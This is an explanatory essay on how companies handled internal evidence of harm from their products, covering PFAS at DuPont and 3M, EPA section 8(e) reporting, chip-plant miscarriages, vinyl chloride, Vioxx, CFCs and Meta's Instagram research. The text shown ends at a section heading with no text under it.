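In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff compared the 39 documents from Robert Bilott's lawsuits with the published research on PFAS. The earliest is a 1961 report by Dorothy Hood, DuPont's chief of toxicology. She found that low doses of the agents used to make Teflon enlarged the livers of rats, and recommended handling them "with extreme care". By 1970 DuPont's Haskell laboratory had found PFOA highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed. In 1979 Haskell reported that two dogs died two days after swallowing a single dose.

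Animal tests often use far higher doses of a chemical than people receive, so DuPont also looked at its workers. In 1978 a company physician, Y.L. Power, reviewed the records of 31 employees who had worked with PFOA and was disturbed to find borderline high liver results in 60 per cent of them. He did not consider the results clinically significant, and thought the group was too small for a statistical conclusion. He also reported that raised liver enzymes were nearly four times as common among staff who worked near Teflon as among employees elsewhere.

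DuPont sent the tests to two laboratories, which found similar trends but defined the normal range differently. The company adopted the wider range. If that raised the cutoff for an abnormal score from 40 to 50, for example, a worker who scored 45 would count as normal. The wider range may have been medically defensible, but it cannot explain why workers near Teflon scored higher than their colleagues. DuPont concluded that there was "no conclusive evidence of an occupationally related health problem".

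3M had found fluorine compounds in its workers' blood, and its medical director published the finding in 1980, adding that he saw no ill effects from the exposure. Outside scientists could learn that these chemicals stayed in the body, but they could not read Haskell's animal studies.

In 1981 a study of pregnant rats attributed eye changes in the fetuses to PFOA. DuPont also had the results of a questionnaire covering eight pregnancies among its workers. Two of the babies had birth defects, both involving the eyes, and a third had PFAS in the umbilical cord blood. About 3 per cent of American babies have a major birth defect, so the chance of finding two or more among eight births is roughly 2 per cent. Eight births are too few to establish a cause, but the similarity to the rat findings was a good reason to investigate and warn the women.

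DuPont moved women away from PFOA and presented the change as a precaution. In April 1981 it prepared an answer for employees: "We know of no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont." The company could perhaps have defended the word "caused", but an employee planning a pregnancy would still have wanted to know about the two babies.

Gaber and colleagues conclude that the industry knew PFOA was toxic forty years before the public health community did. That is about right for harm to people, which an independent panel began to establish in 2011. The gap was shorter for harm to animals, since other scientists were publishing evidence of liver damage in the 1980s, about twenty years after Hood's report. Outside researchers may have been slow partly because nobody sold radioactively labelled PFOA, which is used to trace the chemical through the body, until at least 1990.

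### What section 8(e) requires

The reporting duty applies to any company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical. If the company obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment, it must "immediately inform" the head of the EPA, unless it knows the agency already has the information. The EPA at first took "immediately" to mean within 15 working days, but has allowed 30 calendar days since 2003.

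EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains how a company should decide whether to report a finding. The company should weigh how serious the effect is against how likely people are to suffer it. The more serious the effect, the less evidence of exposure the company needs before reporting. Tumours and birth defects in animals are serious enough to report even if the company believes nobody is exposed. The company should not wait for conclusive proof or carry out a full risk assessment first, and it should not consider the chemical's economic benefits.

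If a laboratory finds tumours in rats, the company has to send the result to the regulator, even if its own toxicologists think the dose was too high for the result to apply to people. The toxicologists may be right, but it is the regulator's job to decide what the result means.

The law has some large gaps. It does not require a company to study anything, or to tell its workers, customers or neighbours what it has found. A company that has stopped making a chemical does not have to report what it later learns about it, according to EPA's *Reporting Requirements*, though some companies report such findings voluntarily.

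DuPont did not report the 1981 cord-blood result to the EPA. It later argued that it had already given the agency similar animal data, which the human data merely confirmed. But the EPA had no other human evidence that PFOA passes from a mother to her fetus.

### The tap water near Washington Works

In 1984 DuPont found PFOA in tap water it had collected from communities near the plant. That May, managers met at headquarters to discuss whether to reduce emissions or replace the chemical, but DuPont kept using it. According to the minutes, the managers considered the available options uneconomic and expected the legal and medical departments to favour eliminating PFOA altogether. They regarded the company as already liable for the previous 32 years, so they counted only the additional liability from continuing.

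DuPont's guideline for PFOA in the community's water was one part per billion. According to a memo on the company's later settlement, posted by EPA (2013), DuPont learned in 1987 that water in homes exceeded this guideline. Tests in 1988 and 1991 confirmed it.

DuPont's Haskell Laboratory linked PFOA to testicular tumours in rats in 1990. In 1991, DuPont drafted a press release stating that the PFOA in groundwater near one of its plants had no known ill effects in people at the levels detected. An internal review that year concluded that the company did not need to notify the EPA because "no health hazards exist based on the information we have". Under the EPA's standard, DuPont had to report a tumour study whether or not it thought the study proved a hazard.

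A 1994 report recommended that the company evaluate less toxic replacements for PFOA, ten years after its managers had considered giving up the chemical. Gaber and colleagues also found that executives wanted at least one confidential memo destroyed.

### The audit programme of 1991

Other companies besides DuPont also failed to report findings. In February 1991 the EPA complained that some companies were using their own risk assessments to explain away serious results. The companies replied that the agency had changed its interpretation of the law, and that the threat of very large fines discouraged them from searching their old files. The EPA denied changing its interpretation but offered a one-time programme to deal with the problem of fines.

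A company that joined had to search its files and submit every study it should have reported. It paid $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. The ordinary maximum penalty was $25,000 for each day of delay, so a single study reported a year late could in theory cost more than $9 million.

The cap made the offer especially attractive to the companies with the most overdue studies. A company reached it with 167 animal studies and could submit the rest without paying more. One with 1,000 overdue studies would pay an average of $1,000 for each. This was unfair to companies with only a few late reports, but it removed any financial reason for a company past the cap to hold back its remaining studies.

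Between January 1977 and November 2013, the EPA received 19,250 initial notices under section 8(e). Companies appear to have submitted about 10,500 of these, more than half, through the audit programme, and only after the government limited the fines. Several companies paid the full $1 million.

The audit gives a broader picture than the lawsuit archives because companies opened their own files, though only volunteers took part. It may exaggerate the problem, since a company could buy protection from a much larger fine by submitting a doubtful study for $6,000, or for nothing once it had reached the cap. Even so, failure to report was clearly common in the industry.

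DuPont took part and signed its final agreement in October 1996, but the EPA still did not have the cord-blood data. In 1997, under the terms of a hazardous-waste permit, the EPA asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont's reply again left out the cord-blood data.

### Kris Hansen's blood samples

3M made its most important finding while checking a suspected error. In 1997 a manager asked Kris Hansen, a 3M chemist, to check an outside laboratory's report of PFOS in blood from the general public. Hansen, who described her work to the news organisation ProPublica in 2024, at first suspected contamination. She checked the equipment and tested more blood-bank samples, but kept finding PFOS. She found American blood without it only in samples from military recruits of the Korean War period, before 3M began selling Scotchgard.

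Factory workers can take in a chemical on the job, but finding it in the blood of donors who have never been near the factory shows that it is also reaching people some other way, perhaps through products, food or water. The old samples strengthened the result because they contained no PFOS. If the laboratory had been contaminating the blood, they should have contained it too.

In 1975 two university scientists, Donald Taves and Warren Guy, found a fluorine compound in blood-bank samples and asked 3M whether its products might be the source. 3M's chemists soon identified the compound as PFOS, but the company did not tell Taves and Guy. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* reviews what the industry knew and reports that 3M's researchers also found PFOS and PFOA in fish during the 1970s.

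This time, in 1998, 3M told the EPA, and in 2001 Hansen and her colleagues published their measurements in a scientific journal. By then gas and liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry, which separate and identify tiny amounts of a chemical, had improved. With these methods, university laboratories could have found PFOS in blood themselves, so 3M could no longer expect to remain the only organisation that knew it was there.

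### Why 3M stopped and DuPont did not

3M announced on 16 May 2000 that it would stop making PFOS and PFOA. It presented the decision as responsible environmental management and maintained that its products were safe. Bernard Reilly, a lawyer at DuPont, wrote in an email that 3M was stopping because "it is too persistent in the environment and gets into our blood".

3M had known since 1975 that PFOS was in the public's blood, so its own findings cannot fully explain the timing of its decision to withdraw PFOS. By 2000, however, the EPA knew as well. Agency officials told reporters that year that they had pressed 3M and would have tried to force PFOS off the market if the company had not acted. 3M was also searching its files for overdue reports under an audit agreement it had made with the EPA in June 1999.

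Liability probably contributed to the decision too. A company whose chemical is in almost everyone's blood has a great many potential plaintiffs, although few people were suing over PFAS then. The decision was also fairly cheap, because the products brought in about 2 per cent of 3M's nearly $16 billion in annual sales, or around $320 million, and the company could reformulate Scotchgard with a different PFAS.

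Hansen's measurements were necessary, but regulatory pressure probably made 3M act on them in 2000, although the company had not acted on the same knowledge in 1975.

DuPont had seen much of the same toxicology as 3M, since the companies shared studies and had coordinated research through Haskell. When it lost its supplier, DuPont built its own PFOA plant in Fayetteville, North Carolina, which began production in 2002. DuPont had more money at stake than 3M, with revenue of about $1 billion a year from products that depended on PFOA, and it had no ready substitute for making Teflon. It was also under less pressure, because the EPA had concentrated first on PFOS.

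Reilly worried about DuPont's silence. He wrote in 2000 that the plant now recognised it had to tell the public before others did, adding "better late than never". That year the local water utility told its customers that PFOA was in their drinking water, and passed on DuPont's assurance that its exposure guidelines protected their health. DuPont and the other American manufacturers eliminated PFOA from their emissions and products by the end of 2015 under an EPA programme.

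### What late reporting cost

The EPA learned of DuPont's research through a lawsuit over contaminated drinking water rather than through the reporting duty. On 6 March 2001 Bilott sent the agency documents he had obtained in the lawsuit, including the 1981 cord-blood data. In September 2004 he sent blood results for twelve people who lived near the plant. They had between 15.7 and 128 parts per billion of PFOA, while the average American had about 5. PFOA has a half-life in people of about 4.4 years, so someone who started at 128 and had no further exposure would still have about 32 after nine years.

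The EPA's case eventually covered eight violations, but most of the potential penalty came from the one involving the cord-blood data. The settlement memo sets out what the agency might have won for that violation. The last row applies both of DuPont's arguments together.

| How a judge might have treated the delay | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Full daily fine from June 1981 to March 2001 | $183.8 million |
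| Same period, with the daily fine divided by 30 because the delay had not directly disrupted the EPA's work | $6.1 million |
| Full daily fine, but only for days within five years of the EPA's complaint | $16.6 million |
| Both limits | About $0.55 million |

DuPont could also have argued that the whole claim was too old, and it would have paid nothing if a judge had agreed. The EPA thought it would have won on the main points, but no judge had ever imposed the full daily maximum under section 8(e).

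The EPA's audit programme had weakened its claim over the tap water. In the early 1990s the agency had issued so many notices, amendments and waivers that DuPont could argue it had been excused from reporting environmental contamination. The administrative judge, Barbara Gunning, said she was having "great difficulty making sense" of how the documents fitted together. For settlement purposes, the EPA agreed to count only the years from 1992 to 1996.

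In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million, which the EPA (2005) called its largest civil administrative penalty ever. DuPont also agreed to spend $6.25 million, most of it on independent laboratory studies of whether its products break down into PFOA and the rest on chemistry teaching in local schools. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reported that DuPont admitted no liability.

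The fine was less than 6 per cent of the theoretical maximum for the cord-blood data alone, and less than four days of revenue from PFOA products. The fine and the projects together cost about six days of that revenue. They would have taken more days of profit to cover, but a company that compared this penalty with the cost of replacing PFOA would still have had little reason to report. The EPA argued that the case would deter others, and noted that companies had sent it considerably more information since it filed the first complaint in July 2004.

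3M paid much less, a penalty of $1,521,481 for 244 violations of the Act that it had found in its audit and disclosed, according to the EPA's *3M Company Settlement* (2006). The penalty averaged about $6,200 per violation, close to what the EPA had charged for an animal study in 1991, and totaled less than two days' sales of the products 3M had given up in 2000. 3M neither admitted nor denied breaking the law, and the EPA reached its own conclusion on only ten of the violations. Several concerned PFOS and related compounds, according to a trade report, Toner News' *3M to pay $1.5 million for EPA violations*.

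Leniency towards companies that report themselves makes sense, because otherwise none would come forward. It works best when companies expect a much larger penalty for keeping quiet, and DuPont's settlement did not give them much reason to expect one.

A notice also has to reach people who can use it. The Intercept (2021) found that the EPA had published 481 section 8(e) reports in 2017 and 569 in 2018, but only one since the start of 2019, leaving the public without information on more than 1,200 chemicals. The EPA (2025) announced in October 2025 that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 notices and sent over 900 of them to other parts of the agency. Evidently, some companies had reported as required, but their warnings had not been read. By mid-December 2025 the EPA had received 25,222 initial notices. Its guidance was more than twenty years old, and the agency planned to publish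 a draft update in 2026.

### The lawsuits cost far more

Residents near Washington Works sued DuPont in a class action, and the settlement paid for an independent scientific panel. Starting in 2011, the panel linked PFOA to kidney and testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis and high blood pressure in pregnancy, among other conditions. In 2006, DuPont had told the EPA it wanted the agency to say publicly that there were no human health effects "known to be caused by PFOA".

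In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, the company it had created to take over its Teflon business, settled more than 3,500 injury claims for $670.7 million. The settlement was 65 times the EPA's fine and averaged about $190,000 per person.

Larger claims followed from governments and water suppliers that had to remove PFAS from drinking water:

- In 2018 3M settled with Minnesota for $850 million.
- In 2023 3M agreed to pay American public water systems at least $10.3 billion. DuPont, Chemours and Corteva, another company descended from DuPont, agreed to pay $1.185 billion.
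- In 2025 3M agreed to pay New Jersey up to $450 million, and the three DuPont companies reached a settlement with the state worth up to $2 billion.

3M also announced in December 2022 that it would stop all PFAS production by the end of 2025. Its payments to the water systems are spread over 13 years, ending in 2036. Damages on this scale could have changed DuPont's calculation in 1984, but the managers at that meeting would have had to foresee claims made more than thirty years later.

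## Companies that changed a product or process after hazard findings

3M stopped making PFOS under pressure from the EPA, when PFOS products made up only about 2 per cent of its sales. Other companies have changed their products or processes after research showed harm, but few such cases are on record because a company that removes a hazard seldom has to release its internal documents. Digital Equipment, IBM and Merck learned of the harm from studies they had paid for, B.F. Goodrich from deaths among its workers, and DuPont from two university chemists.

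### Miscarriages among chip workers

In 1984, production workers at a Massachusetts chip plant owned by the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation became alarmed at how many of them seemed to be having miscarriages. Digital hired Harris Pastides and Edward Calabrese of the University of Massachusetts to investigate. They surveyed 744 people, more than 80 per cent of those who had worked at the plant since it opened in 1980, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Miscarriages--Reaction to Computer Chip Study Is Strong*.

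Workers make chips in "clean rooms", where the air is filtered to keep out dust, but they also handle solvents, acids and toxic gases. In Digital's study, 18 per cent of pregnancies had ended in miscarriage among women who worked elsewhere, which is about normal. Women who mainly handled solvents had lost five of 17 pregnancies (29 per cent), and women who mainly handled acids and gases had lost seven of 18 (39 per cent). Only the 39 per cent rate was further from normal than chance could easily explain, and one fewer miscarriage would have lowered it to 33 per cent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Digital's worker-health study* reported that nobody had medically confirmed the miscarriages. Calabrese himself said that this was "not the definitive study".

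Digital confirmed the results after the Boston Globe reported them, and offered pregnant women work off the production line, according to Tech Monitor. The telephone company AT&T, which also made chips, strongly recommended that all pregnant women on its production lines transfer, and guaranteed them comparable pay. Intel and two other California manufacturers told their employees about the study but did not change their policies.

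Transferring a woman away from the chemicals protects her only once she knows she is pregnant, and many miscarriages happen in the first weeks. Ted Smith, who ran a community group in Silicon Valley, said the industry should remove the chemicals rather than the workers. He wanted it to replace glycol ethers, a family of solvents known since 1982 to cause birth defects and other reproductive harm in laboratory animals.

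The industry had another reason to investigate further. A 1986 law allowed California's health department to enter workplaces and collect information, and Shanna Swan, one of its officials, said the department was interested in doing a follow-up study, with the industry or on its own. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade group, eventually paid for a study at 14 companies, and Swan was one of the researchers. UC Davis' *Miscarriages Tied to Making Computer Chips* put the cost at $3.8 million and said the university team had designed and run the study independently. The association also set up an outside panel of scientists to advise on the study.

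IBM commissioned its own study from Johns Hopkins University, hoping to put to rest the charge that chip work was dangerous, according to Time's *Chemical Caution*. The researchers interviewed 1,963 women from two plants. Schenker, Gold and colleagues (1995), in *Association of Spontaneous Abortion and Other Reproductive Effects*, reported the results of the 14-company study and compared all three:

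| Study | Size | Miscarriage rate in clean rooms | Rate elsewhere | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 34 clean-room pregnancies | 35.3% | 17.8% | 1.98 |
| IBM | 1,174 pregnancies in total | 16.7% | 15.1% | 1.40 |
| 14 companies | 891 pregnancies in total | 14.1% | 10.4% | 1.43 |

The last two relative risks are adjusted for other differences between the women, so they do not equal one rate divided by the other. Both were much lower than Digital's, and either one alone could have been due to chance.

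Comparing women by the chemicals they handled gave the stronger evidence. At IBM, women with the most potential contact with ethylene-based glycol ethers had 2.3 times the miscarriage risk of women with none, and women with less potential contact had 1.3 times the risk. In the 14-company study, women with the highest exposure to these and two related solvents lost ten of 33 pregnancies. Clean-room workers who handled neither these solvents nor a fluoride etching mixture had no extra risk, which suggests that the clean room itself did not raise it.

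Because these results still depended partly on what women remembered, Schenker's team also followed about 400 women using daily urine samples, which can reveal a pregnancy before the woman notices it. Clean-room workers lost 63.2 per cent of their pregnancies and other workers 45.5 per cent. Both rates are high because the tests picked up very early losses that women usually mistake for a late period. This part of the study included only 53 pregnancies, too few to be conclusive alone, but the difference was in the same direction as in the interviews.

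In 1992, IBM warned its workers, other chip makers and the EPA about two solvents before final results were available. Researchers had found ten miscarriages among 30 pregnant women who had worked with the chemicals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Chemicals Linked to Miscarriages*. That December, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that chip companies were developing alternatives to ethylene-based glycol ethers.

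The change was probably fairly cheap, because the companies could keep making the same chips with a different solvent. Propylene-based glycol ethers, close relatives of the suspect chemicals, had done less harm in animal tests, and Schenker's team did not find that miscarriages rose with exposure to them. Even so, the change came a decade after the animal findings. The hazard also continued after the American studies. In 2002, researchers in Taiwan reported further evidence that ethylene-based glycol ethers made it harder for women in chip plants to conceive.

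### The liver cancers at Louisville

B.F. Goodrich, a tyre and chemical company, made PVC plastic from vinyl chloride gas in Louisville, Kentucky. In January 1974 it discovered that three long-serving workers had died of angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer. It told federal health officials on 22 January and the public the next day. The CDC, the federal disease-control agency, reported four cases since 1967 in a section of the plant that employed about 270 people (*Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers*, 1974).

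Unlike Digital's seven miscarriages, the four angiosarcoma cases at Goodrich could not have been bad luck. Doctors saw only about 25 cases a year in the United States, so a group of 270 people should produce one roughly every 30,000 years. Counting former workers would shorten that interval, but by far too little to make four cases in six years plausible, so Goodrich could not reasonably have asked for a larger study before acting.

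Cesare Maltoni, an Italian scientist working for European manufacturers, had already found the same cancer in rats that breathed vinyl chloride at 250 parts per million, half the American workplace limit. American companies knew of his results but had agreed to keep them confidential. The campaign group EWG quotes a trade-association record from January 1973 in which the companies agreed to describe their own planned research to the press with "no reference to the European studies" and no mention of cancer. Industry executives worried that their handling of health data might look like an illegal conspiracy.

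Another Italian researcher had published evidence of tumours in rats in 1971, but the rats had been exposed to 30,000 parts per million, 60 times the limit, so it was easy to doubt that the finding applied to workers. The companies held back Maltoni's results, which were much harder to doubt.

Goodrich deserves credit for disclosing the deaths quickly, but the industry could have warned workers at least a year earlier. Publishing the rat results would have encouraged regulators to set stricter rules for every manufacturer at a time when nobody outside the industry knew there was a problem. The deaths were harder to keep quiet because families and doctors knew about them and death certificates recorded them.

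Goodrich also acted before any new rule required it. On 15 February, Kenney (1974), a Goodrich vice president, wrote to a customer in Bolivia that the company's plants had reduced exposure to the gas to below 50 parts per million. He warned that small amounts remained in the plastic but avoided saying that it caused the cancer. DuPont, by contrast, had not initially warned Goodyear about ortho-toluidine.

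The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, then went much further than Goodrich had. It cut the exposure limit from 500 parts per million to 50 in an emergency order, and then to 1, averaged over an eight-hour day. Manufacturers said they could not meet the final limit and took OSHA to court. According to an earlier industry-commissioned study, a strict standard could cost $65 billion and eliminate more than two million jobs.

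The court upheld the limit. *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*, in the Environmental Law Reporter, complained that the judges had dealt "almost cursorily" with whether the industry could comply, and said the economic effects might be serious. The United States was making more than five billion pounds of PVC a year, for products ranging from pipes to phonograph records.

The vinyl chloride industry spent less than $300 million on compliance, roughly a quarter of what the government's consultants had forecast and less than half of one per cent of the industry's own forecast. The industry had assumed that plants would close. Instead, manufacturers found ways to seal their equipment and remove leftover gas from the plastic, which also saved raw material. By December 1975, B.F. Goodrich was publicising its results in *Progress in Vinyl Chloride Containment*.

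A company threatened with regulation has a reason to overstate the cost of complying, but it may also not know how to comply, because few engineers work on the problem until a limit takes effect.

### Vioxx and the outside monitoring board

Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999 as an arthritis painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older drugs. To test this, it ran a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 patients took either naproxen, an older painkiller, or a high dose of Vioxx. The trial ended in March 2000. Patients on Vioxx had less than half as many serious stomach and bowel problems as those on naproxen, but five times as many heart attacks.

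In the VIGOR trial, patients taking Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks as patients taking naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen might protect the heart, as aspirin does. No patients took a placebo, so the trial could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. But to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

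The paper also left out three heart attacks among the Vioxx patients, reporting 17 instead of 20, compared with four among the naproxen patients. In 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published it, said that Merck authors had known of the three in time to include them. Merck replied that the three heart attacks had happened after the cut-off date set in advance for counting heart problems. Cut-off dates are normal, but the one for heart problems was a month earlier than the one for stomach problems, and this difference favoured Vioxx.

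Merck gave the VIGOR results to the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in June 2000. Vioxx's label did not include them until April 2002, and Merck marketed the drug heavily in the meantime.

The evidence that ended sales of Vioxx came from Merck's APPROVe trial, which tested whether the drug could stop polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, from returning in the bowel. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the trial's final analysis, reports that 2,587 patients with a history of polyps took either Vioxx or a placebo for up to three years. The trial was double-blind, so neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which. Because the comparison was with a placebo, Merck could no longer attribute the difference in cardiovascular events to naproxen.

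The people running a double-blind trial cannot see whether one group is coming to harm. Sponsors therefore often appoint a monitoring board of outside doctors and statisticians, who review each group's results during the trial and can recommend stopping it.

In September 2004 APPROVe's board recommended stopping the trial about two months early. By then 46 of the 1,287 patients on Vioxx had suffered a heart attack, stroke or other confirmed event caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September.

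Published accounts give this difference either per year of treatment or over the whole trial. BioCentury's *Vioxx rofecoxib cancer data* (2004) gave yearly rates of 15 events per 1,000 patients on Vioxx and 7.5 on placebo. Over the whole trial, the figures were about 36 and 20 per 1,000, so Vioxx accounted for about 16 extra events per 1,000 patients. In *Failing the Public Health*, the cardiologist Eric Topol used the figure of 16 to argue that the drug might have seriously harmed tens of thousands of people.

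Withdrawing Vioxx, which had brought in $2.5 billion the previous year, was far more expensive for Merck than changing a solvent. A board of outside experts had told Merck to stop giving the drug to volunteers because of the risk. That made the withdrawal harder to avoid, because the company would have struggled to explain why it was still selling Vioxx to everyone else. But the board had no power over sales, and the decision to withdraw the drug was Merck's.

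A monitoring board also cannot make a company run a trial. Topol argued that Merck could have started a suitable heart study quickly, for a fraction of what it spent advertising Vioxx to the public. He blamed both Merck's executives and the FDA's leaders for failing to act. He seems to have been right about the delay, since four years passed between the trials. A comparison with placebo might have taken even longer if Merck had not hoped to sell Vioxx for a new use.

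In Merck's defence, other painkillers carried some of the same heart risk as Vioxx. The FDA concluded in 2005 that large long-term trials had not clearly shown the newer painkillers to be worse for the heart than most older ones. This makes it harder to choose between painkillers, but it does not justify not telling patients about the heart attacks in the VIGOR trial.

### DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs

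Chemists outside the industry discovered the hazard of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from harmful ultraviolet light (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021, *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*). DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer. It had begun paying for basic ozone science in 1972 and helped set up a joint research panel (Smith, 1998, *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*).

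On 30 June 1975, DuPont said in a *New York Times* advertisement that it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that some chlorofluorocarbons endangered health by depleting ozone. *Du Pont*, a critical case study of the company's strategy, presents this promise alongside a trade-magazine report from the following month, in which DuPont's chairman called the ozone-depletion theory "a science fiction tale".

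A promise made before the evidence arrives is useful because the company commits itself while it still thinks it may be proved right, and critics can later hold it to the promise. But DuPont did not define reputable evidence, name anyone to judge it or set a deadline for stopping.

That let DuPont demand more evidence over time. In 1979 the company said that nobody had detected ozone depletion. Requiring detection was a tougher test than the one in the advertisement, because good evidence of a danger can exist before anyone measures the damage. CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades, so by the time scientists can measure a loss of ozone, some further loss is unavoidable.

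In the mid-1970s, without waiting for such measurements, the US government began to phase out CFCs in most spray cans, then their largest use. According to a later DuPont position statement, total CFC production stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983. In 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production over about a decade.

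On 22 February 1988 three US senators challenged DuPont to keep its promise. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the promise still stood but that the evidence did not justify ending production. Later that month a panel of scientists assembled by NASA announced that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. Three weeks after Heckert's reply, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Heckert called the panel's report "important new information", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

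A measured ozone loss over the part of the world where most people live finally gave DuPont enough evidence to act. Outside scientists established the loss, but DuPont decided whether it met the terms of the company's promise. DuPont also chose its own pace, setting a goal of "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" but no date, in a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. A month later, 15 makers of foam food containers agreed to switch to safer substitutes by the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. Their task was easier because they only had to buy a different gas.

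DuPont also had a commercial reason to support a phase-out. Its patents on CFCs had expired in the 1940s, so any chemical company could make them, but DuPont could patent a replacement. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that CFCs were becoming less profitable, and that international rules offered DuPont and a few other producers a more profitable market. The head of DuPont's CFC division spoke in 1988 of "a billion-pound market", according to Dialogue Earth.

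Limits on CFCs could even make them more profitable for a while. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* describes how DuPont's executives realised that limiting the supply of CFCs would raise their price. For example, if a treaty halved the amount a company could sell, but customers who needed the gas for their refrigerators paid three times as much for it, the company's revenue from CFCs would rise by 50%.

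Substitutes only partly explain DuPont's decision. The company had identified a leading alternative, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, but it went on defending CFCs for years. Customers had little reason to pay more for a new chemical while the old one was cheap and legal, so the substitute became valuable only once governments restricted CFCs. Substitutes also don't explain the timing, because DuPont had the same patents and much the same market on 4 March as it did three weeks later. The obvious new fact in those weeks was the panel's report. Smith adds that management had been consistent throughout the dispute, so a change of leadership cannot explain the reversal either.

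DuPont could probably afford to keep its promise because of substitutes and the treaty, and the report made breaking it embarrassing. The INSEAD business-school case *DuPont's Choice* (2026) examines why the company did not act in the early 1970s. No warning had been published before 1974, and even after that, the company had no outside judge to tell it whether the conditions of its promise had been met.

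DuPont could have appointed an outside judge of the evidence in 1975. For example, it might have promised to halve CFC production within two years if the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, concluded that CFCs were likely to deplete ozone by a stated amount. Senators would then have had a test to apply, much as the monitoring board of Merck's APPROVe trial gave the company a recommendation it had to answer. DuPont would have risked giving up a product over a mistaken forecast, which may be why it left the terms of its promise so vague.

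HFCs, the main replacements for CFCs, don't deplete the ozone layer, but they do trap heat. About twenty years later, DuPont was supporting a phase-out of HFCs as well.

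## Meta's research on its users' mental health

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported on unpublished research by Facebook (renamed Meta the following month) into its photo-sharing app, Instagram. The newspaper used documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. One slide was headlined "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Unlike DuPont, Facebook had no duty to report such findings to a regulator. Adam Mosseri, who ran Instagram, told the newspaper he was "actually very proud of this research".

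### What the Instagram surveys measured

The headline came from a survey that Facebook's researchers shared internally in November 2019. It had 22,410 respondents in six countries, according to Digital Wellbeing's *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms*, which reproduces the leaked slides. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, a version with the company's comments, explains the procedure:

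1. Each person answered six randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about "hard life moments" in the past 30 days, such as loneliness or trouble with body image. The problem did not have to involve Instagram.
2. Anyone who answered yes at least once got further questions about one of those problems.
3. One of these asked whether Instagram had made the problem better or worse, or had no impact.

So only girls who already had a body image problem could say whether Instagram made it worse, and fewer than 150 teenage girls answered. About a third of them said it did, which is very different from a third of all girls. Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, gave Facebook's reply as its head of research, with these results for teenage girls who reported each problem:

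| Problem | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | About 33% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |

Even a random sample of 150 girls would give the body image figure a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 25 to 40 per cent. The real uncertainty was larger because the sample was not random and Facebook had not adjusted for who chose to respond.

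A second study from 2019 covered teenagers in the United States and Britain. Fitton, Read and Thompson (2022) report in *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health* that it had 2,503 survey respondents and 40 participants in focus groups in London and Los Angeles. Another slide that the newspaper quoted, "Teens blame Instagram for increases in the rate of anxiety and depression", was based on those 40 participants, all of whom had reported problems such as low mood or poor self-esteem.

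In the same survey, 13 per cent of British teenagers with suicidal thoughts and 6 per cent of their American counterparts said the thoughts had started on Instagram. Raychoudhury replied that these were only about 1 per cent of everyone surveyed, or some 26 teenagers. If that share held among all teenage users, it would still mean 10,000 in every million.

Facebook's main objection, which is correct, was that the studies measured what people believed about Instagram and not what it did to them. A girl who dislikes her body may blame Instagram for a feeling she would have had anyway, or fail to notice that the app is making it worse. The objection applies equally to the favourable answers, though Raychoudhury stressed that on 11 of 12 problems more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Facebook acknowledged in its comments on the slides that the positive answers were not causal evidence.

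Meta acted on some of its research. On Instagram, it added well-being guides and a way to report posts about eating disorders. It also tested hiding the number of likes a post receives, in an experiment called Project Daisy. According to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a draft discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, the change improved teenagers' well-being and made likes less important to them, but it reduced engagement and measures related to revenue. Meta did not commit to hiding likes by default for all teenagers until its 2026 settlement with the states.

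### A week without Facebook

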